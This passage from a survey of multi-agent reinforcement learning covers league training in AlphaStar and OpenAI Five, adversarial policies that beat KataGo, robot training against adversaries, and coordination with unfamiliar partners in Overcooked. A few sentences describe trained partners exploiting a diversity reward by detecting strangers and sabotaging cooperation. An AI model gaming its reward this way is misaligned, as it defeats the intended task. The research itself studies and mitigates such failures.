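| Half latest version, half favored past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a rating almost as high as the combined method, but the agent forgot how to beat some of its own earlier versions. Adding past opponents to self-play raised the rating only slightly and mainly improved worst-case performance. Training only against past versions kept worst-case performance high, but progress was slow, at least within the experiment's 10 billion steps.

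Adding exploiters improved both the main agents' rating and the league's score against other leagues. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 when league exploiters were added as well. Of the 57 test opponents behind these ratings, 20 were league exploiters from the full training run, which probably favored agents that had practiced against exploiters. In the contest between leagues, each league played the mixture of its members that the other could exploit least. The league scored 6% with main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. A high score means that a league can exploit its rivals without being easy for them to exploit, but the score doesn't reflect weaknesses that no player in either league has found.

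The league contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles. Among players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they were not just cycling through the same strategies.

To test the main agents on held-out opponents, the researchers trained 17 agents without exploiters, each to follow one human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents beat a growing share of these opponents as training went on, which is good evidence that the main agents had learned more than how to beat the league. However, they had practiced strategies drawn from human games, so the new opponents' general plans were probably familiar to them.

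### Anonymous matches on a public server

AlphaStar then played people on the game's official server under anonymous accounts. The final version won 61 of 90 games against opponents the server matched to its strength, and it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The version trained only to imitate people was rated above 84%.

These games measure average strength against strong and varied opponents. The opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they couldn't study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play. They had to stop an earlier round of matches because AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised after 50 games.

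### OpenAI Five

OpenAI gave the public a better chance to look for weaknesses in its system, OpenAI Five. The system played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a hero with special abilities. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in games limited to 17 of the 117 heroes.

OpenAI Five's training setup was simpler than AlphaStar's, with no exploiters and no human games. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that the agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. The games against past versions were meant to keep it from forgetting how to play against a wide variety of opponents. The training program lowered a past version's score whenever the current agent beat it, and chose versions with higher scores more often.

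The program also randomized the game itself, including the heroes on each team, their starting strength and the items they bought. It varied the health of Roshan, a powerful creature that early agents could not defeat. If Roshan had always been at full health, early agents would have learned never to approach it, and they would have kept the habit even after becoming stronger. With random health, Roshan was sometimes weak enough to kill, so the agents could discover that fighting it was worthwhile. The researchers also assigned heroes at random to different parts of the map to stop them from crowding together, but a later comparison found little benefit.

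Five days after the championship match, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. The system played 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team gave up and left. Excluding those games, it still won about 99%.

Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Berner and colleagues do not explain how these teams won. Some may have been very good, or lucky. But a reliable trick that only a few teams knew would barely change the overall win rate.

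A second agent also showed that OpenAI Five was not invulnerable, despite its 99.4% win rate. OpenAI trained this agent from scratch for two months on the final version of the game, with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. It was a stronger player and was not trained to find a particular flaw. Exploitability counts losses both to stronger players and to opponents trained to find flaws, so OpenAI Five was highly exploitable even though almost no human team could beat it.

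### Rewarding opponents for being different

A pool can grow large without becoming varied, because many of its members may learn the same strategy. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki et al., 2021) studied how the choice of opponents affects this. It trained groups of agents together in three games, including StarCraft II, under nine rules for who trains against whom. Two agents that train against each other have the same objective and tend to end up with the same strategy, but if A trains against B, B against C and C against A, each has a different objective and can specialize.

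They also found that agents became harder to exploit when they trained mostly against opponents who beat them, and better at exploiting others when they trained mostly against opponents they already beat. This supports AlphaStar's division of labor, in which the main agents practice mostly against players that still beat them. But not all of the results from the simple games held in StarCraft. One rule for adapting the choice of opponents made the group collapse onto a single agent, and having all the agents play each other worked unexpectedly well.

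Another approach is to reward difference directly. In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (2025), Jing, Li and colleagues train a pool of opponents together with a network that watches a game and guesses which of them is playing. At each step, an opponent gets its normal reward plus a bonus equal to

log q(k | history up to now) − log q(k | history up to the previous step),

where q is the probability that the network gives to the right opponent, k. If an action raises this probability from 25% to 50%, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. An opponent therefore earns more by playing in a way that nobody else in the pool does. The program also replaces the weakest opponents with copies of the strongest, so that strength increases along with variety.

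The researchers select opponents from the resulting pool, spread evenly from weak to strong, and train an agent to recognize and respond to them. In competitive, cooperative and mixed games, this agent performed better on average against unfamiliar opponents than one trained on a fixed set. But the bonus offers only limited protection against weaknesses. For example, two football opponents could earn it because they circle in different directions before every kick-off and are easy to tell apart, but if they then played identically, the agent would learn nothing new about football from the second.

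### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

Language models can now write the opponents as well. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used one to write programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and the goal of each is to crash the others while it keeps running. The language model proposes changes to a program, and the simulator shows which changes make it win more often.

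The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. But each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs on average, so a player who had to choose one in advance would usually have lost.

They then evolved programs in rounds. The winner of each round joined the history, and the next program had to defeat all its predecessors together in one battle. Over 96 runs, the winners beat or tied a larger share of 317 unseen human programs from round to round. This happened even when each new program faced only the previous winner, an arrangement that makes no progress in rock-paper-scissors. This is probably because some Core War programs are better than others overall, so an agent can improve even while it cycles through strategies. Each round also started its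 search from all the earlier winners, so even these runs kept old solutions.

Training against a longer history of opponents mainly reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners, which fell by 77% when agents faced up to ten past winners instead of one. As with AlphaStar, an agent that practiced only against its latest rival could become strong and still lose to opponents that its predecessors had beaten.

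Variety during the search mattered too. The method keeps the best program of each behavioral type, sorted by how many processes it starts and how much memory it touches. When the researchers kept only the single best program instead, each round produced worse results, especially the later rounds. Yet the winners of separate runs gradually began to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as different. If developers combined such winners into a pool, the members might share many weaknesses despite their different code.

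One of the strong programs that Kumar and colleagues single out beat or tied 84.5% of the human-written programs. It lost to the rest, none of which had been written to defeat it.

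## Does a diverse set of opponents protect against an attacker trained afterwards?

If an agent is sold or free to download, a determined attacker can play a private copy millions of times and keep whatever strategies win. The people who met AlphaStar on the public server had no such copy. Researchers imitate this kind of attack by freezing an agent, so that it stops learning, and training a new opponent that is rewarded only for beating it. The new opponent is called an *adversarial policy*, or attacker for short.

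Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this test in 2020, using simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games through self-play. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the attackers needed only 3% as many training steps as the robots they beat. It also describes a game where one robot had to stop the other from getting past. The attacker fell over and curled into a ball, which destabilized its opponent. Gleave's team then trained the losing robot against this attacker. The robot learned to cope, but it became worse against ordinary opponents, and a second attacker trained in the same way beat it.

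A win rate alone means little in this test, because anyone with enough computers can train a stronger player, as OpenAI did with its second Dota 2 agent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins at a chosen rate, as a share of the computing power used to train the defender. Repeating the defender's training from the start would use 100% of that computing power and produce an equal player, which would win half its games. An attacker that needs only 5% to win most of its games has probably found a flaw. Checking that the attacker is otherwise a poor player helps confirm this.

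A successful attack proves that the agent is at least that easy to beat, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the agent is robust, because the attacker's training may have got stuck.

### Training a robot against several disturbances

Gleave's robots had practiced against one kind of opponent and then against one attacker, so an obvious remedy is to train against several attackers at once. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tried this on simulated robots that walk or hop alone. Each attacker is a separate network that adds its own signal, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum, to each motor command, and gains whatever reward the robot loses. This interference stands in for errors in the simulator.

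They illustrate the problem with a single adversary using a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. With several adversaries, the program picks one at random for each episode. Once the robot has learned to counteract one adversary, another can gain by pushing from a different side. Nothing rewards the adversaries for being different, so any variety comes from their random starting weights and the randomness of training.

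The researchers swapped adversaries between separate training runs to test whether the robots had learned to resist only their own. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while robots trained with three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. This is an easier test than Gleave's, since the swapped adversaries had learned to disturb a different robot.

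The researchers also changed the friction of individual body parts in eight combinations that no robot had trained on. The table gives the average reward in these tests for a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
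| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using several adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper but hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots, though its designers had the advantage of knowing that friction and mass would vary. On Half-Cheetah it did poorly even under the conditions it had trained on, scoring 3,864 there against 5,659 for a robot trained with no variation. The policy had become good at low friction and poor elsewhere. A better average was clearly possible, so the training must have missed it. Domain randomization became the most robust method when Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, whereas the adversaries needed no such tuning.

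On Hopper, the test reward rose with up to three adversaries, then roughly declined as more were added, up to eleven, the most that fit in the computers' memory. The total amount of training was fixed, so each additional adversary left less for the others. The researchers suspect that the reward declined because the robot spent its time beating half-trained opponents, but they did not establish this.

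### Eighty opponents at laser tag

Czempin and Gleave removed that limit by giving every opponent as many training steps as the agent. They also used Gleave's harder test, which trains new attackers against the frozen agent. In each round of training, n opponents learned to beat the agent, and the agent then learned to beat all of them. The opponents again differed only in their random starting weights. This takes n + 1 times as much compute as training the agent alone.

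One of their games was the laser tag that Lanctot and colleagues had used. Two players with a limited view move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The agents trained for 25 million steps, either in self-play or against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. The attackers trained for up to 50 million steps, and the researchers recorded when each began to outscore its target.

The attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average against self-play agents, and almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. Larger populations generally gave more protection, though the results were noisy and each increase in size added less than the one before.

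The protection took a lot of computation. Training 81 networks for 25 million steps each takes about 2 billion steps, while the attack took just under 30 million, or about 1.5% of that total. Against an agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps, the attack took up to 60% as many steps as the agent's training. Compared with self-play, the defender therefore needed 81 times as many steps, but the attacker needed only about twice as many. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile for a company that has plenty of computers and can limit how often outsiders play its agent. More self-play usually brings no benefit once an agent has stopped improving, so using the extra computation on diverse opponents would at least add some protection.

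The attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, however, the attackers' average result got worse after about 20 million steps. This doesn't show that self-play is safer in the long run, because the individual results varied widely. Some self-play agents were very hard to attack and others were easy, and the researchers suspect that training an attacker against them is less stable. Training with a population produced more uniform agents.

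### How many opponents does a game need?

In the other game, Simple Push, two opponents protected the agent as well as sixteen did. The game has two landmarks, and only the defending player knows which one is the target, so the other player has to work it out by watching. The usual attack failed on the original game, so the researchers added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless messages, which a sensible player would ignore. With 50 or more possible messages, attackers could beat a self-play agent, apparently by confusing it.

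Agents trained with 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents all resisted an attacker trained afterwards about equally well. When the attacker had as much training as the agent, it did no better than the opponents the agent had practiced with. With twice as much, it did slightly better.

Czempin and Gleave conjecture that the number of opponents a defender needs depends more on how many high-level strategies a game offers than on how many situations can arise. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies, while laser tag allows more variation in how strategies are carried out. If they are right, training with a population could be feasible even in very complicated games, as long as those games have few sensible strategies.

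Two games are limited evidence, and they differ in many ways besides the number of strategies. The weakness in Simple Push came from a channel that the researchers had added, and they acknowledge that very little variety may be enough to remove that weakness. It is also unclear how to count strategies. A neural network may treat two ways of playing as quite different even if a person would call them the same, and this can matter a lot, as it does in Go.

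### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines. Recent versions need as few as 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

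In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's network for any position but could not read its weights. Each attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones as it improved.

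The first attacker tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing while behind on points, which let the attacker end the game and win. This attacker needed 0.13% as much training as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker the same way against the patched program, it learned an entirely different attack.

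In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, and sometimes until the last move. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, where one move can take over an hour. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo by the researchers' estimate, or 10% by a later one.

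Apart from this trick, the attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. A member of the team who plays Go well learned the trick from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a match in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But the match rules gave him two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

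### Adding examples of the attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same attack.

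Tseng and colleagues then trained two attackers against the KataGo network of December 2023, which had had a full year of this practice. The first won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another cyclic attack. The second won 91% at 512 visits with a new method, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rules forbid it to recapture. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its practice, and by May 2024 the attackers' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. The researchers then adapted an older cyclic attacker to the new network, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The adaptation took the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network.

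So a few examples were enough to stop a known attack, in this case within months, but they did little against the next one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The researchers also tested a more systematic defense, *iterated adversarial training*. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won again or used up its training budget. Games against all earlier attackers stayed in the defender's training data.

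At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few percent of games. The defense had worked by the measure used in most of the previous section, performance against a pool of known opponents.

The defender did much worse against attackers it had not trained against. The attacker trained in the ninth round, which no defender had trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained another attacker without using any of the intermediate defenders, starting from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before the cyclic attack had appeared. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% as much computation as the defender. They called it the atari attacker, after the Go term for stones that can be captured on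 the next move, because it leaves many of its stones in that state as bait.

The defense did have some value. At 4,096 visits, the atari attacker won only 4% of games, and its progress had stalled. A third new attacker's win rate dropped in the same way, from 91% to 5%. This may reflect real protection at high search, but the original cyclic attacker also made little progress for hundreds of processor-days before it suddenly found a method that worked.

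Hardening KataGo also made it weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used the same amount of search.

### Changing the network

Every program with the cyclic weakness used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network might compute the safety of stones with a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. With enough search, the new program reached the level of top human players. The old attacker, after further training, beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

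Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The original attacker beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and in all the experiments above, the networks lost to new attackers.

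The table collects the main results. The cost of an attacker includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defender | Attacker | Cost, as share of defender's training | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
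| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The last attacker took more computation in total to train than its target, a transformer, because the transformer had only a short training run. But adapting the attacker to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

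### Too little diversity, or the wrong remedy?

The final defender had trained against nine attackers, but they weren't very varied. Each started from the one before, so all of them descended from a single ancestor, and all used the cyclic attack. The nine rounds therefore don't prove that training against varied attackers fails.

The defender also had little practice. The nine rounds of defense took 282 processor-days in total, about 1.3% of the computation used to train the 2022 version of KataGo. In three rounds the attacker never became very good against the latest defender, so the next defender had less to learn from it. Tseng and colleagues partly blame a lack of diversity in training, and think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that after KataGo practiced against cyclic positions, an attacker needed more computation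 for each gain in win rate. They thought much more of this practice might make attacks require too much computation to be practical.

The defender lost to new versions of the cyclic attack, which counts against this reading. If it had failed because it trained against too few strategies, it should have lost to something like the two-stone gift, which it had never seen. The new cyclic attacks varied in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, differences a human would hardly notice. An amateur who knows to capture the inner group before the ring is in danger can handle practically all of them, whereas the network seems to have learned a separate answer to each version.

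Inheritance can account for the resemblance among the nine attackers in the series, but it can't explain why the atari attacker also ended up with a cyclic attack. That attacker branched off before its ancestor had discovered the cyclic attack.

Whether the training population covered the attack depends on what counts as the same situation. If all cyclic attacks are one situation, the population covered it and the defender should have been safe. If each shape of ring is a separate situation, most of them had no weight in training, and the bound from the first section gives no guarantee for them. This also counts against the more hopeful version of Czempin and Gleave's conjecture. There may be few ways to trick KataGo as people count them, but the number of opponents a defender needs probably depends on how the network divides up those ways.

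Nine related attackers were probably too few for this network, and nobody knows whether 900 unrelated ones would be enough. An experiment could test whether the problem is too little diversity or the way the network learns. Researchers would train several defenders for the same length of time against one, ten or a hundred unrelated attackers, then give new attackers the same amount of training against each defender. If the new attackers' win rate fell steadily as the number of original attackers grew, more diversity would be worth adding. If it stayed level, the fault would lie in how the network learns. None of the Go studies did this, and in the laser tag experiment the total amount of training grew along with the population.

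### What remains to try

The main obstacle to a larger collection is the computation needed to train attackers. Over the nine rounds, training them took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce attacks with less computation, for instance by disturbing the network's internal signals directly instead of searching for moves that confuse it. They also propose policy-space response oracles, which might discover the cyclic attack during training and remove it, and DeepNash, a method that approximates a Nash equilibrium and has mastered the board game Stratego. Nobody in these studies tried either method on Go.

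In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested population methods against new attackers in the fighting game Street Fighter II. They trained agents, froze the best ones and trained an attacker against each. An agent that had practiced only against the game's built-in player lost 99% of its rounds. Agents from a small league lost 94%, and those from policy-space response oracles lost 97% or 88%, depending on which side of the screen they played. People could beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics such as a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

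These agents were much weaker than KataGo or AlphaStar. The built-in player at its hardest setting beat most of them. The league also trained only four agents at a time for each side, so the result is weak evidence about what a large league could do. Still, it is the most direct test of these methods so far, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats its conclusion that it is difficult to produce agents that are hard to exploit with existing methods.

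A more recent experiment suggests that defense is easier in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Trained attackers won an average of about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly became harder to exploit without any special population of opponents, although a stronger attack might have won more.

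All of these tests freeze the defender, but a developer could keep updating it while attackers are still learning to beat it, as in some defenses that Tseng and colleagues mention. In their nine rounds, learning to stop a known attacker took between 8 and 85 processor-days, while training the next attacker took between 238 and 1,195. A developer who notices the losses could therefore repair the agent faster than an attacker could find a new weakness. That is good enough for a Go server, where the first few losses do no harm, but not for a self-driving car, where the first loss could be a crash.

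## Does practice with many partners prepare an agent to work with strangers?

An agent can fail badly with a new teammate, even though the teammate isn't looking for weaknesses. Suppose two people walk toward each other in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and collide otherwise. Neither rule is better, so it only matters that both people follow the same one. A *convention* is an arbitrary habit that partners come to share and that a newcomer does not know.

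Self-play in cooperative games tends to produce agents that know only one convention. In a competitive game, an agent that settles on one strategy gives its opponent a reason to look for a counter, so training keeps producing new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that the opposite happens in cooperative games. Suppose two copies of an agent learn to pass each other by keeping left. Neither gains by trying the right, so the agent stops seeing partners who do. It passes its own copy every time, but an agent from another training run may have learned to keep right, in which case the two collide.

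Researchers look for this problem with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose a task involves four choices like the one in the corridor, and each training run settles every choice at random. Two agents from separate runs will agree on all four in only one pairing out of 16.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Much of the research uses a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players share a kitchen laid out on a small grid. They carry onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both get the same reward for each delivery. The layout determines what they have to agree on. One kitchen is a narrow ring, where it helps if both players walk around it in the same direction. In another, a divider keeps each player in one half of the room.

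In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues used this game to test how well agents cooperate with people. They recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with this imitation. The agent scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play did. Training a group of agents together was not enough, because agents score higher when they play alike, so the group drifts toward one convention.

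### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is expensive and can raise privacy concerns. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead used simulated partners, in a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 agents independently in self-play, with different random starting weights so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half of its final score, and one from the end. This gave them 96 partners, from beginners to experts.

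They then froze the pool and trained a new agent with partners drawn from it uniformly at random. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. As in AlphaStar's league, the pool keeps old copies, but here they represent less skilled players. These copies require no extra training.

These less skilled copies mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent had never met.

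| Partner | Full method | Experts only | Experts only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In the last column, the partners also differed in network size and in whether they had memory. This variety helped when the pool contained only experts but added nothing to the full method.

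The researchers then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent had the highest average score, ahead of teams whose agent had trained with an imitation of humans. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative. It moved around more than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one. People stood still much of the time, which self-play agents had hardly ever encountered in a partner.

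The agents in this study worked with new people in kitchens they already knew. Their simulated partners had also all trained for the same reward, which limits the range of behavior an agent can learn from them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so every agent in a self-play pool makes only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup. In the example, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils this person's soup because none of its training partners made tomato soup.

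Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Bidirectional Distillation* that old copies in general cover only behavior that has already appeared in training. They trained agents with co-players that alternately imitated the agents' past behavior and moved away from it. These agents did best in 22 of 25 tests with unfamiliar groups, across five games that included cooperation, competition and social dilemmas. They did much worse without the phase in which co-players moved away from past behavior, though the researchers tested this in only one game.

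### Making partners differ on purpose

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to produce different conventions, so 32 training runs could in principle all settle on the same one. The *maximum-entropy population*, a method from 2021, gives partners a bonus for making the population as a whole harder to predict. The bonus is larger when half the partners turn left at a crossing and half turn right than when they all turn left.

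CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), measures how different partners are by how badly they play together. It rewards each new partner for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partners. A partner can exploit this reward by learning to recognize strangers from some small signal and then refusing to cooperate with them, even if it has no new convention. CoMeDi therefore also trains the partner to play well with its copy from positions that a stranger helped to create, so that signs of a stranger are no longer a reliable cue for sabotage.

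In a test with 25 people, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner. The other three included an agent trained without the protection against sabotage. The researchers also checked which conventions people followed in situations where the conventions differ. The usual self-play convention worked well in only half of those situations, so an agent that knew only that convention would often have coordinated poorly with people.

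The same loophole makes it hard to use hostile partners, like the adversaries that pushed Vinitsky and colleagues' walking robots. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, note that adversarial training in cooperative games rewards agents for sabotaging their own task, which stops further learning. An agent can learn how games are lost by facing an opponent that plays to win, but it learns nothing about cooking from a partner who blocks the only pot. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead limits the search for difficult partners to those that a generative model of cooperative play can produce.

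### Partners with a specialty

A population can be varied as a whole and still teach the agent little. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2024) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. *Diversity* is the entropy of what the whole population does, for example which recipes it cooks. *Specialization* is how predictable each partner is on its own, and the paper measures it as minus the average entropy of the individual partners.

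Suppose a kitchen offers four recipes. In one population, each of four partners has its own recipe and always cooks it. In the other, each partner picks a recipe at random every time. Each recipe comes up a quarter of the time in both populations, so both have a diversity of 2 bits, but specialization is 0, the maximum, in the first and −2 in the second.

Charakorn and colleagues found that agents trained with unspecialized partners did worse with new partners. This is probably because a partner who will cook anything lets the agent steer the game toward the easiest recipe and get little practice with the others. A partner who insists on carrots makes the agent practice recipes that use them.

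They also measured how often partners fail even with an ideal teammate that can cook everything. Partners trained to score badly with each other, as in CoMeDi but without its protection, were diverse and specialized but often failed this test. Adding the protection reduced these failures but sometimes made the partners lose their specialties. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second set of partners to cooperate with the first. Each new partner had to adapt to its teammate's specialty to earn any reward, and it had no incentive to copy the sabotage. Agents trained with the second set were more robust than those trained with the first.

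A few distinct partners may be enough in a simple game. *PopGen* (2026), which generates partners from written descriptions of behavior, kept the pool at eight partners and varied how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies so that the amount of practice stayed the same. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the agent's performance with new partners by 34%, and the pool then seemed to cover most ways of playing Overcooked. Partners can also behave differently but call for the same response, so *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) and *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) look for partners that require different responses.

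Even a good pool of training partners helps only if the agent can work out whom it is playing with. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), each partner supports only some of the possible conventions, and the agent has to find out which.

### One partner, many kitchens

Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with copies of itself but put it in a different kitchen each time. McKee and colleagues had already found that training on varied levels helps agents cooperate on new levels. Jha's team asked whether varied levels alone could also prepare an agent for new partners.

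The first test was a small game with two green squares. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. In the basic version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so one agent has to go up and the other down. Self-play agents from separate runs often failed when paired. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better, but they failed when the squares moved. Agents trained with random positions had never seen the basic version, but they scored 0.93 in it, where a perfect partner would score about 0.96. They did equally well in 100 other new arrangements.

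For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens. They trained each agent in these varied kitchens for 3 billion steps and compared it with agents trained for the same number of steps in a single kitchen. The single-kitchen agents included Fictitious Co-Play agents and agents from E3T, a method that trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random. The varied training never included the five standard kitchens, but its agents still scored higher in cross-play there than agents trained in those kitchens.

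The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens. Training with varied partners had taught them nothing they could use in a new kitchen. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn sequences of movements, like going to the third cell from the left, much as the racing drone memorized its track.

In their study, 80 people played in two of the standard kitchens. The agents from varied kitchens delivered more soup with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agents and somewhat less than E3T, though E3T had trained in these two kitchens. People rated the agents from varied kitchens the most adaptable and least frustrating, and these agents bumped into people least often. Staying out of the other cook's way is useful in almost every kitchen and with almost any partner, unlike a habit such as heading for the third cell, which works in one kitchen.

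The new kitchens were fairly similar to the training ones. The generator takes its walls from the five standard kitchens and moves the pots, ingredients and counters around, so both sets of test kitchens use familiar walls. But the same tests were far outside the training of an agent that had practiced in only one kitchen. Extra practice in a single kitchen improved the agents' cross-play in that kitchen but made them worse in new ones.

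### Many partners in many kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained several self-play agents, each across many generated kitchens, and saved early, middle and late copies of each. They used six agents and their copies as training partners and held out two more for testing. They then trained a new agent, the *cooperator*, with the frozen partners, again across many kitchens.

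The cooperator has to adapt to an unfamiliar room and an unfamiliar partner at the same time. To help it, the researchers gave it a second task. At each step, a recurrent network condenses everything the cooperator has seen in the game into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action. Another uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen, and training penalizes bad predictions. Written out, training maximizes

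J = expected return − λ · E[ −log p(next state | z, own action) ],

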